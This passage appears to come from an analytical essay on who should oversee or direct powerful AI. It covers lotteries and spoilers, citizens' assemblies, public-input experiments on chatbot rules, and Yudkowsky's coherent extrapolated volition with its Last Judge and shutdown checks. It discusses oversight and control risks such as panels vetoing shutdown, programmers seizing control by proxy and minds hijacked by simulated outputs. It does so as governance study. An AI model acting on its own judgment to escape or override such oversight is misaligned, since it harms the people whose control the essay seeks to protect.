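More generally, if a share *p* of people are spoilers and each can do *h* times as much harm as anyone else can do good, the lottery is worth (1 − *p*) − *ph*, which is negative when *h* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*. With one spoiler in a hundred, *h* has to exceed 99, and with one in a million it has to exceed 999,999. Worse threats also produce worse deals. If spoilers could produce −10,000 instead of −100, the lottery would be worth about −99, and the majority would accept a guaranteed outcome nearly that bad. Cederborg sees no limit to how bad the deal could get, as long as the AI can think of something much worse.

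A reviewer of Cederborg's post pointed out that the problem could arise among just five people sharing a cake if one of them is a sadist, so it doesn't require billions of people or extreme torture. By the formula above, it would arise if the sadist could do more than four times as much harm as the others could do good.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use random dictatorship as the starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably see this, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

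The objection depends on how much harm the drawn person could do. Nobody knows whether 1 percent of people are spoilers, but the formula shows that the objection holds for a much smaller share if the harm is large enough. If the worst option on the ballot is worth −1 instead of −100, the same lottery is worth +0.98 and the spoilers can't threaten much harm. Drawing a ballot may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between a few harmless settings for a chatbot, but it is a terrible way to choose the principal of a system that can do almost anything.

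Majority voting would remove the spoilers' leverage, but Cederborg warns that even a narrow majority could then do anything it liked to everyone else. Cederborg suggests that the AI instead ignore any preference about Steve unless the preference expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI considering it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would then carry no weight, so they could no longer use it as a threat. Someone would still have to decide what counts as concern, since a fanatic may believe that punishment is good for Steve's soul.

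### Spoilers on a panel

Suppose that a developer draws 100 people from the same population, in which one person in a hundred is a spoiler. The chance that the panel includes at least one spoiler is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The chance that it includes 51 or more, enough to win a majority vote, is about 6 × 10^−74.

Whether the 63 percent matters depends on the voting rule. If the panel decides by majority, a lone spoiler can only argue and vote like everyone else. If decisions must be unanimous, the spoiler can block every one, or demand concessions in exchange for not blocking them, much as the fanatics do in Cederborg's parliament.

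A veto does the least damage when the AI system does nothing until the panel agrees. If the panel must approve a new use of the system, an obstructive member can delay something useful. But if the panel must agree before anyone can shut down a dangerous system, that member can keep it running.

Majority rule leaves a different risk, because 51 members can approve something that ruins the lives of the other 49, even if the panel has no spoilers. The majority may be selfish, or it may share a mistake with most of the population, in which case the jury theorem implies that a larger panel is more likely to decide wrongly.

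Requiring a large majority reduces this risk without giving everyone a veto. If 80 of the 100 members must agree, spoilers need 21 seats to block a decision, and the chance of that is about one in 10^21. But any 21 ordinary members can also block a decision, so the rule favours whatever happens when the panel can't agree.

These figures assume that the developer draws from the whole population and that everyone selected serves, but real panels consist of volunteers. If spoilers volunteer more often than others and make up 5 percent of the pool, about 99 percent of panels will include at least one spoiler. A spoiler majority remains virtually impossible, so a developer who worries about who volunteers has another reason not to require unanimity.

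### How organisers draw a panel

Organisers usually start by inviting thousands of people at random. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that typically only 2 to 5 percent agree to take part, and that some groups, such as college graduates, agree more often. Organisers therefore set quotas when they draw the panel from the volunteers. For example, they might require a panel of 40 to include between 19 and 21 women, with similar ranges for age, education and other characteristics.

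Quotas make the panel look more like the population, but they give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen. Suppose 200 graduates and 100 other people volunteer for a panel of 30, and the quotas call for 10 graduates and 20 others. Each graduate has a 5 percent chance of a seat, while each of the others has a 20 percent chance.

Some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection is unavoidable, but Flanigan and colleagues found that a widely used method created far more than necessary. It added people to the panel one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to cause a quota problem later. In eight of the ten real panels they examined, this method gave some volunteers at most about a 0.3 percent chance of selection. Most of these volunteers belonged to several overrepresented groups.

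Their own method, LEXIMIN, works with whole panels instead of adding one person at a time. A computer starts with a few panels that meet the quotas and assigns each a probability, so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has the highest possible chance. It then searches for another valid panel that would raise this lowest chance, adds it to the list and recalculates. When no other panel helps, the lowest chance is as high as the quotas allow. The computer then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel according to these probabilities.

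The panel with the most volunteers had 1,727 people for 110 seats, so the average chance of being selected was 6.4 percent. The older method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03 percent or less, while LEXIMIN gave every volunteer at least 2.6 percent. By June 2021, one British organisation alone had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels.

Volunteers can't easily check a calculation like this, so Flanigan and colleagues helped turn one draw in Michigan into a public lottery. They prepared 1,000 panels, numbered from 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits. Each volunteer could look up how many panels included them. Someone on 47 panels had a 4.7 percent chance of being chosen. An AI company would have good reason to copy this, because outsiders might otherwise suspect it of repeating the draw until it got a panel it liked.

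LEXIMIN selects fairly, but only from people who volunteer. *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the method, argues that volunteers are usually very unrepresentative and expresses doubt that quotas make up for it. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures for an assembly that the centre, part of a Swiss technical university, organised with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers sent letters to 7,000 randomly chosen people in French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 members from that group, giving people different chances of selection to make the assembly more balanced.

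| | Answered the survey | Volunteered | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Place themselves far to the right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The weighted draw more than reversed the volunteers' lead in education and corrected part of the political imbalance. But the comparison starts with people who answered the survey, and nine in ten of those invited didn't. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put some of them off. The members were also keen voters. Quotas could correct for that too, but they only work on differences the organisers think to measure. Compulsory service, which many countries use for juries, could solve most of this, but only a government could impose it.

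### Why use a lottery at all?

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero argued in *Against Elections* (2014) that elections work badly when voters can't tell whether their representatives are serving them well. Companies with a stake in the outcome can tell, and they can spend money to influence who runs and what the winners do. Guerrero proposed replacing a general legislature with a separate one for each subject. Each would have 300 members, chosen by lot for three-year terms, who would hear from experts before making laws.

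In AI oversight, few voters could say whether an official was right to accept a safety test, while the company that ran the test knows exactly what it wants from the official. Overseers chosen by lot have no campaign to fund and no party to please. In *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, Procaccia, a computer scientist who worked on LEXIMIN, compares them to politicians who "grow a spine" once they decide not to run again.

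Like politicians who aren't running again, panel members chosen by lot have less reason to listen to the public, and voters can't remove a lazy or foolish one. Companies can still approach members once their names are known, offer them jobs after they serve, or influence the staff and experts who brief them. A rule against later employment in the industry would help, as it would for an expert committee.

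Supporters of lotteries also argue about who has the right to decide. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that technology companies, experts and politicians shouldn't settle the social questions about AI by themselves, because AI affects everybody. Not everyone can take part in every decision, but a lottery lets people take turns. DemocracyNext accepts that deliberation takes time and suggests that slowing decisions a little may be an advantage.

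Some proposals are global. An essay in Fortune (2023) imagined a world assembly that would agree on limits for AI and a universal bill of rights, while local assemblies worked out specific policies. Its precedent was a European Union conference in 2021 and 2022 that included four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that would set the pace of the most advanced AI development. She wants it to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of both AI companies and national governments.

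A panel of 100 people drawn by lot from the whole world would include about four Americans, although the United States is home to most of the leading AI companies. The panel would therefore probably represent people whom current arrangements leave out, but for the same reason it is hard to see why the American government would obey it. Independence from governments protects the members from pressure, but they would still need governments to enforce their decisions.

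### Diversity and ability

Landemore has also argued that a randomly chosen group may make better decisions than a group of the ablest people. In *Democratic Reason* (2012), she drew on a 2004 paper by the economist Lu Hong and the social scientist Scott Page, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

Hong and Page simulated problem solvers searching for the highest number on a ring of 2,000 positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver checked three distances ahead, all between 1 and 12 positions, such as 2, 5 and 11. It moved whenever it found a higher number and stopped when none of the three distances led to one. In a group, the next member continued from where the last one had stopped. Groups of ten solvers picked at random reached about 94.5 on average, while groups of the ten that did best alone reached about 92.6.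 The best solvers tended to check similar distances, so they got stuck in the same places.

The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on which of two solutions is better, that nobody ever makes a solution worse, and that for every solution short of the best one, somebody in the population can improve it. It also assumes that one type of problem solver is the best on average. In a large enough pool, the top performers will then all be copies of that type and will get stuck on the same solutions. A large enough random group will almost certainly include people who can, between them, improve every solution short of the best one, so the group will reach the best one.

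Suppose an excellent reviewer finds eight of the ten flaws in an AI system's code. Ten reviewers who work exactly as she does will find the same eight. Ten weaker reviewers who each find a different set of five may find all ten between them.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this result in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She argued that the theorem is trivial without its notation, because its assumptions already guarantee that the random group succeeds and that the copies sometimes fail. She also thought that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness in a search, not of diversity among people, and that neither result could support claims about real groups.

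Thompson's criticism is a strong objection to using the theorem to defend a lottery among the general public. The theorem requires that, for every imperfect solution, someone in the group can improve it. This condition fails when everyone shares a systematic error, such as a dislike of hedged answers. The others must also be able to recognise the improvement. A programmer can demonstrate a bug by making the code crash, but a panel that disagrees about whether an AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals may have no way to tell which members are right.

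The reviewer example doesn't depend on the theorem, because people with different blind spots do catch different mistakes. It supports choosing varied people who can all do the job. A code review team drawn from the general public would be diverse but would find very few bugs. A developer could instead draw the team by lot from several hundred qualified security engineers, which would also make it harder to pack the team with friends.

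### What public input has changed

AI companies have asked the public for advice, but mostly without lotteries. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write principles for a chatbot. A survey company recruited the participants to match the population on characteristics such as age and income. They cast 38,252 votes on short statements about how an AI should behave and contributed 1,127 statements of their own.

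The researchers turned statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. They trained one small model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other on a test of social stereotypes and did about as well on language and mathematics. This was a research experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added a principle from it, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

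OpenAI's 2025 survey asked about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries to judge answers rather than write rules. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

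Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and staff decided which to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI didn't check with the participants that the proposals reflected what they meant. It said that changes to a rule were less likely to succeed the higher the rule ranked in the Model Spec's order of priority. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about public opinion but had no authority.

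Organisers of citizens' panels have used real lotteries to choose members, but the panels addressed their proposals to governments and the public instead of changing a model. The 40 members of a Swiss panel made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. They described AI as a "good servant, bad master" and called for limits on what AI systems can decide for themselves.

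In spring 2026, residents of Snohomish County in Washington State spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. Organisers posted 15,000 invitations. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* adds that the organisers delivered about 250 more by hand to social services and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. From the people who volunteered, they then drew a sample that matched the population.

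The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, a page by one of the organisers, puts the assembly's membership at 40, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) puts it at 29. It is unclear what happened to the other 11, but if they dropped out, the final group may have been less representative than the one the organisers drew.

Members received $500 each and could use free childcare, which makes it easier for people with young families or low incomes to attend. They passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80 percent support in an anonymous vote. Among other things, they wanted humans to make all final decisions and staff to say when they had used AI to answer an email. A proposal that the county use AI to help employees but not to replace whole departments failed with 79 percent support, one vote short if all 29 members voted.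 The county council had promised in advance to respond to the recommendations but had not promised to adopt them.

The parliament of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia has planned a more formal response to a randomly selected assembly. All its members will debate the assembly's proposals and then send them to the relevant committees, according to *Citizens' assembly on public services with AI*. Some other events are called assemblies but don't choose their members by lot. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on an assembly of stakeholders that recommended a permanent citizens' assembly for the United Kingdom, chosen by random sampling.

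### Populism and low public knowledge

In the Swiss survey, 53 percent of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI, and 27 percent didn't know who should be mainly responsible for governing it. Critics of public input worry that it would produce rules based on misinformation, prejudice or whatever is popular at the time, which some call populist drift. An AI system that followed such opinions might treat an unpopular minority badly, and more consistently than any human official would.

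This objection is stronger against polls than against panels. Someone answering a survey has little reason to spend hours learning about a subject, but panel members are given time to learn and experts to question. The Snohomish group included people who weren't sure what a large language model was and others who worked with AI. Al Hleileh, an AI expert who spoke to them, was struck by their questions. They asked what would happen to their data if another company bought the county's supplier, and whether they would ever know that an algorithm had influenced a decision about them.

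Some members also changed their minds. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county from using AI at all, but came to see how it could help with translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI daily, began to give more weight to its social effects. These are two people's accounts, and they don't show that the members learned enough to make good decisions. A better test would be to ask members factual questions before and after they served, and compare their answers with those of people who volunteered but lost the draw. Since a lottery would have separated the two groups, the comparison would be close to a randomized experiment.

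Panels also give considerable power to the people who run them. In Snohomish, Jessica Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering members away from the environmental effects of data centres. The facilitators wanted to focus on what the county controls, but eventually agreed to attach environmental proposals as an appendix. No county employees spoke to the assembly, because the county executive wanted to protect its independence. Members therefore had to write rules for people they couldn't question. A company that organised its own panel could influence the result much more by choosing the speakers and the subject.

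A small panel is also an imprecise measure of public opinion. A random sample of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a sample of 1,000. If the public is split 55 to 45, a panel of 40 could easily lean the other way before deliberation begins. A developer should use a survey to learn what people think now, and a panel to learn what they might think after studying the question.

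A panel also cannot supervise a system minute by minute. Each Snohomish member worked for about 40 hours, so the group spent about 33 person-hours on each recommendation it passed. That is reasonable for a rule that a county will apply for years, but too long for approving a coding agent's request to delete a file.

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, asks which questions about AI suit an assembly, rather than whether assemblies are good in general. In a debate in Snohomish, for example, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found to be wrong more than 15 percent of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5 percent. How many errors to tolerate is a question of values, which ordinary residents have as good a claim to answer as anyone. But measuring the error rate takes technical skill, and a sensible limit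 depends on whether the system sorts emails or helps with emergency calls.

The members recommended giving that work to a permanent human oversight board of independent technical experts, community members and county employees, rather than doing it themselves. The board would classify each system by its risk and decide how to audit it.

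## Coherent extrapolated volition and the choices it leaves open

Raters, experts and members of citizens' panels all judge with the knowledge and values they have now. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, an AI system would instead act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and understood themselves better. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Someone must still decide whose volitions count, how the system extrapolates them and whether to accept the result, even though CEV seems to remove the need to choose overseers by consulting everyone's volition instead of relying on representatives.

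### From a wrong guess to a volition

Yudkowsky begins with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but it is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked without helping him. Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

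Working this out requires only one fact, and Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside the boxes. The task is much harder if Fred is a hunter-gatherer and the question is how to program a superintelligence. He would need years of education, he would have to answer moral questions he can't yet ask, and he might end up rejecting much of what his people believe. Chance events along the way could lead him to choose quite different programs. His present wishes still matter, though, because he wouldn't want a machine to turn the whole solar system into paperclips, even if he has never heard of them.

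CEV extrapolates people in four directions:

- *If we knew more.* Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- *If we thought faster.* Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought.
- *If we were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Without the hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so his volition doesn't include the killing.
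- *If we had grown up farther together.* People influence one another, so the AI should model how they would argue and learn together, and not what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The AI should also ignore any desire that a person would want it to ignore, and replace the whole procedure if people would prefer a different one.

To extrapolate people's volition, the AI would start from a model of each person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain. Yudkowsky called the next step "something complicated" and didn't say how to carry it out.

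### When the system should act

An extrapolation can be unreliable in several ways. *Spread* means that it has no single predictable result, as when there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* means that your wishes contradict each other, as when you would refuse a banana but complain about not getting one. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to you as you are now. It is short if you would readily agree, medium if you would need a long education first, and long if you would find the result incomprehensible. Fred's volition for box B is at a short distance, and his volition not to kill Steve is at a medium distance.

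*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's volitions, without much spread, muddle or strong opposition. It isn't the same as majority support. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak, muddled wish shared by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent. He gave no formula, but if a strong wish counted eight times as much as a weak one, the minority would have a weight of 0.8 (0.1 × 8) against the majority's 0.6. Arbital applies this to animals. Most people probably wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a future with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it.

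Ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers miss this kind of information, as they did with the students who needed to hear about Pell Grants. But measuring how strongly people feel requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can change the outcome. If a strong wish counts only five times as much as a weak one, the minority's weight falls to 0.5 and the majority wins.

CEV also requires less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Suppose there are a thousand possible futures. A veto against one of them leaves 999 open, while a command to bring one about closes all the others, so the command should need much more agreement. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 percent probability that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop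 anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The rule works less well when a veto is broad. A veto against any change in how people live, for example, would close off most of the thousand futures.

If volitions are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should pause, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. If they agree on only some things, it should act only on those. Arbital suggests that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might never agree on the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings.

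### Obsolete in two days

The essay was already out of date when it appeared. Yudkowsky added a note that his thinking had changed within two days, because he had confused describing a starting procedure, meant only to find out what humanity wants done next, with describing a pleasant world that such a procedure might create.

The rules about coherence suit the pleasant world, where people with different wishes have to compromise. In a starting procedure, they could make the programmers' mistakes permanent if any large change, including a change to the rules themselves, needed very broad agreement. Yudkowsky therefore wanted to allow a complete rewrite of the procedure when agreement was strong enough, without bargaining with everyone who objected. This makes the programmers' errors easier to correct but minorities less secure, since the first rewrite might remove the rule that lets 10 percent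 block 60 percent.

Yudkowsky kept the basic idea but later judged it unsuitable for a first advanced AI. Arbital explains that a system running CEV would have to act on its own on an open-ended task, which is harder to make safe than a limited one. Even phrases such as "know more" involve value judgements that developers would have to teach the system. In *AGI Ruin*, a June 2022 essay published by MIRI, the institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky called the approach "far out of reach for our first try". He thinks what people really value is too strange and complicated for developers to teach correctly without practice.

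Arbital recommends building an AI for limited tasks first, then using CEV to decide what the developers should do next. But somebody has to set those tasks, check the results and decide when the world is ready for a second system. CEV doesn't help choose these people, although they would have a great deal of power and could decide never to hand it over.

### Advice for one's enemies

Yudkowsky thinks the programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it is only fair that he own the world. Anyone else who wanted to own the world would have to ask the programmers for a general rule that didn't mention their own name, and nobody would recommend a rule that favours Dennis.

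He then imagines programmers from al-Qaeda who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and wise enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would tell an atheist American who was building one. He would refuse if they told him to obey the Qur'an, but they might persuade him to distrust his present opinions and extrapolate what he would want if he knew more. They would also ask him to include the rest of the world in the extrapolation, to guard against his deepest errors. He would give them the same advice. Each side could accept this advice and still expect greater knowledge to prove its own beliefs right.

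Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks. If they had built a superintelligence and given it their values, it might have spent eternity arranging glorious deaths in battle. Letting its values change at random would have been no better, because not every change is an improvement. With CEV, the Greeks could have specified which changes count as improvements, such as those that come from learning new facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. They wouldn't have needed to know which values would result, and we wouldn't have to live by the ones they held at the time.

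The same page compares CEV to the experimental method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron would each object to an AI that assumed the other's figure, but they could agree to settle the question with evidence. The comparison explains why rivals might accept CEV before they know the outcome. However, it makes CEV look better than it is, because the result of CEV depends on whose minds the AI extrapolates, while an electron's mass doesn't depend on who measures it.

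One reader asked Yudkowsky whether a few rare people might have a better vision than humanity as a whole. He answered that the AI would need a standard for recognising them, and that if the programmers wrote it, they would be "taking over the world by proxy". And if the wisest people alive still aren't wise enough, the AI would have to extrapolate them too, so it might as well extrapolate everyone. This is a good argument against trusting the programmers' favourites, though it assumes that the AI can extrapolate a foolish or cruel person as reliably as a wise one.

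### Whose volitions count

The extrapolation base is the set of people whose volitions the AI extrapolates. Arbital proposes including everyone now alive, with equal weight. That choice leaves out animals and the dead and includes babies, so it needs some defence.

The page gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, if people would come to care about animals after more thought, their volitions will protect animals anyway, and if they wouldn't, including animals might be an irreversible mistake. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things, such as to rule over other animals and make them suffer. Third, only some people care about animals, so it seems fair to require those people to use some of their own influence to protect them.

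Arbital admits that the people who build the system could also use the first two reasons to justify extrapolating only themselves. If they would come to care about everyone else after more thought, their volitions would take care of everyone else, and other people's volitions might contain something horrible. The case for including all humans but no animals therefore depends on the third reason and on the fact that animals don't fund the project, permit it or get angry about being excluded.

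Leaving out the dead has a similar justification: they can't object, and the living can decide to include them later. The decision matters a great deal, however, because demographers estimate that more than 100 billion people have died, so with equal weights the dead would outvote the living by more than ten to one. Many of them held views about women, slavery and religion that most people alive today reject, although extrapolation is supposed to change such views where they rest on mistakes.

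Young children and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI can't complain about exclusion either. Arbital includes them because ignoring powerless living people seems much nastier than ignoring the dead, because they will live in the future that the AI creates, and because their relatives might object. These are decent reasons, but they weaken the case for excluding animals, since a newborn calf will also live in that future and some people would be angry on its behalf.

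Babies raise a further difficulty because, at six months, they have no wish to become ordinary adults. Yudkowsky feared that an AI which extrapolated each baby separately might turn it into a "super-infant", cleverer but hardly human. This is one reason he wanted a single procedure for all of humanity, in which adults' volitions could require that babies grow up in the usual way. Babies would be part of the extrapolation base, but other people's volitions would largely determine what happens to them. Yudkowsky also thought that a collective procedure could later give each person control over their own life, or extend citizenship to chimpanzees, whereas a procedure that began with separate individuals could never change the rules between them.

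### Is equal weight a natural choice?

Supporters of CEV call equal weight for every living person a Schelling point, meaning an option that people would settle on without discussion because it stands out. A commenter on Arbital's page disagreed, and listed other rules that people might propose:

| Who should count | Who might favour it |
|---|---|
| Every living person, equally | Supporters of democracy |
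| Every creature an AI could plausibly extrapolate | People who care about animals |
| People in proportion to their present influence | The rich |
| Every human who has ever lived | Traditionalists |
| People who would have existed in future generations | Parents of many children |

The commenter thought none of these options stands out enough to settle the argument. Suppose someone became dictator of the world tomorrow and wanted to behave decently. She could divide all resources equally or leave everyone with what they have, and people could reasonably object to either.

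CEV is meant partly to give people no reason to fight over a superintelligence. The commenter argued that this requires giving each person enough influence to make cooperation worthwhile. Equal weight gives almost no influence to the researchers, investors and officials whose help the project needs, because each of them gets only one vote in about eight billion. Great wealth for everyone might satisfy people who only want a comfortable life, but it wouldn't satisfy those who care about how the whole world turns out, because many of their wishes conflict.

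The short reply to this comment, which its writer didn't expect to satisfy the commenter, pointed to new sections of the page on why CEV should include everyone and on what to do if most people are selfish. The defence of including everyone is that Alice has no good way to persuade strangers that the AI should follow her volition and not Bob's. They would agree only if they thought hers was closer to their own, and by then it would be simpler to include everybody. Arbital adds that the living are an easy group to define and already take part in politics.

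This works well among people who have to justify themselves to one another. It does less to answer the commenter, who worried about people powerful enough to act without justifying anything. A government with the only superintelligence may not care that its claim would fail to persuade Carol and Dennis. Equal weight may well be the fairest of the five rules, but someone would have to enforce it against people who stand to lose from it.

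### The people who write the procedure

Even a procedure that can rewrite itself needs a starting point, and Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers choose it. Different reasonable starting points might all lead to the same result, or to different results that each look best by their own standards. He wasn't troubled by this as long as the result was a good world to live in, and pointed out that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could change history too. But a programmer, unlike the bird, may be able to predict which version of the procedure favours her own views.

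She would have many chances to do so. To extrapolate Fred, the AI has to teach the simulated Fred new facts in some order, and people often interpret later evidence in light of what they heard first. If Fred learns about Steve's crimes before he learns about Steve's childhood, he may never forgive him. The programmer also has to decide how far to extrapolate, which desires Fred would disown, and how to weigh his wish to be a better person against his wish to be left alone.

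Another decision is how detailed the AI's simulations of people should be. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious, in which case the AI would be creating a person and then deleting them. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher models would be enough. They might, for instance, let the AI be 99 percent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 percent of people agreeing on something. But a ban on conscious simulations requires a definition of consciousness, and he worried that the ban might distort the extrapolation of what people would think consciousness is.

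Yudkowsky would also allow the programmers about three tries in all, in case the first version of CEV fails or produces something terrible. He measured this as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), where one bit is a choice between two options. More tries would let them keep going until they found a result they liked. If one version in ten happened to suit the programmers' own tastes, they would find such a version 10 percent of the time with one try, 27 percent with three and 81 percent with sixteen. Arbital also argues for stopping early because the version that finally passes may be the first one whose flaws nobody can see.

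### The person who may only say stop

A programming error could destroy the world if nobody looks at the result of the extrapolation before the AI acts on it, but programmers who look may be tempted to change whatever they dislike. Yudkowsky suggested that they might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the result and could tell the AI to proceed or stop, but could not change the result. He wasn't sure whether a good theory of safe AI would require one.

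The judge's job is very difficult because a good future might look appalling. If Americans in 1800 had seen the year 2000, even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people, and might have wondered whether abolition was worth it. Ancient Greeks might have stopped their own CEV after seeing that its result included too few glorious deaths. But if they had refused on principle to look, a mistake in their procedure could have turned them all into paperclips.

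Arbital proposes that the judge reveal only the answer. A volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that nobody can ask what was wrong and adjust the procedure to their liking. This would keep the judge's reasons secret, but a judge with serious doubts would have to die to act on them, which is a powerful reason to answer 1. If the programmers may start again after each refusal, repeated refusals also become a crude way to steer the outcome.

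All the difficulties of choosing an overseer therefore apply to choosing this judge. Nobody can test her on similar futures with known answers, because there aren't any. She might also be unusually exposed to persuasion, since Arbital warns that a simulated future could contain things that directly take over the mind of anyone who looks. Adding more judges would reduce the risk from one bad choice, but people of the same era may all be horrified by the same harmless custom.

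### When most people are selfish

The judge is partly there in case humanity's volitions turn out to be bad. Yudkowsky considered a world in which only 20 percent of people care about being good to others, even after extrapolation. The other 80 percent wouldn't vote to harm themselves, but they might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them. The victims don't exist yet, so they have no votes, and only the kind minority would object.

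In 2004, Yudkowsky refused to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the system. He expected that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He also thought that imposing his own list would amount to taking over the world, and that the al-Qaeda programmers would say so. The system's own programmers could only refuse to start it or let a Last Judge stop it.

Arbital calls this the "selfish bastards" problem and makes it harder. Now 90 percent of people are selfish, and they would enjoy absolute power so much that counting the strength of people's wishes doesn't save the minority. To win, the other 10 percent would have to care more than nine times as strongly. This differs from the problem of spoilers, a few of whom could extort everyone else under the wrong bargaining rules. The page's solution is a check by everyone who contributed to the project:

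1. The AI extrapolates everyone alive and works out what their volitions jointly favour.
2. It separately extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and finds out whether they would accept the result. They can only approve or reject it.
3. If they approve, the AI carries out the result.
4. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would, with unchecked power, act without caring about other people's wishes or welfare.
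5. The extrapolated contributors approve or reject this fallback. If they approve, the AI carries it out. Otherwise it shuts down safely, and people think again.

Extrapolated people might foresee the veto and change what they ask for to get past it, so the AI removes their concern about the veto before extrapolating them. The contributors might also reject a tolerable result because they expect to prefer the fallback, so the AI considers only whether they would find the first result too horrible to allow.

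Arbital defends the fallback as poetic justice. Suppose Alice demands that the AI include the part of her that would override everyone else if it could. She can hardly call it unfair to override that part, since she sees nothing wrong with doing the same to others. The defence of the final shutdown is instead that fairness doesn't oblige people to run a machine they would regret having built.

The check is less drastic than letting the contributors rule, because they can't write any part of the result. But it still gives them a power that nobody else has, so it abandons the principle that the builders get no larger vote. Most of the world's people would contribute nothing and have no part in the veto. Arbital also leaves open how to weight the contributors. The weights might depend on what each person achieved, on what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, or on how much they did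 compared with what they could have done. Suppose a billionaire gives $10 million, which is 1 percent of her fortune, and a nurse gives $5,000, which is 10 percent of his savings. She gets 2,000 times his weight if weights depend on the amount given, but he gets ten times hers if they depend on the share of wealth given.

The check also assumes that the contributors are kinder than the people they are checking. That may be true of volunteers who give money to protect humanity, but a project to build the most powerful machine in history could also attract people who want power. If most contributors were selfish, their extrapolated volitions would approve the result the check is supposed to stop.

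### Would people agree after more thought?

Yudkowsky gave some reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because each side of a conflict wants to harm the other, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because they loved everyone. This idea is attractive, but it is only an analogy and doesn't cover indifference. The indifference of billions of people to animals, for example, doesn't cancel out.

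More thought may also make people disagree more. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether powerful people would come to share the correct moral view in a world with superintelligence. CEV doesn't need that much agreement, but the reasons for doubt apply to both. People now agree about the value of health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter both want to cure malaria. Once technology can do nearly anything, the first may want to fill the universe with undifferentiated bliss, which the second would find nearly worthless.

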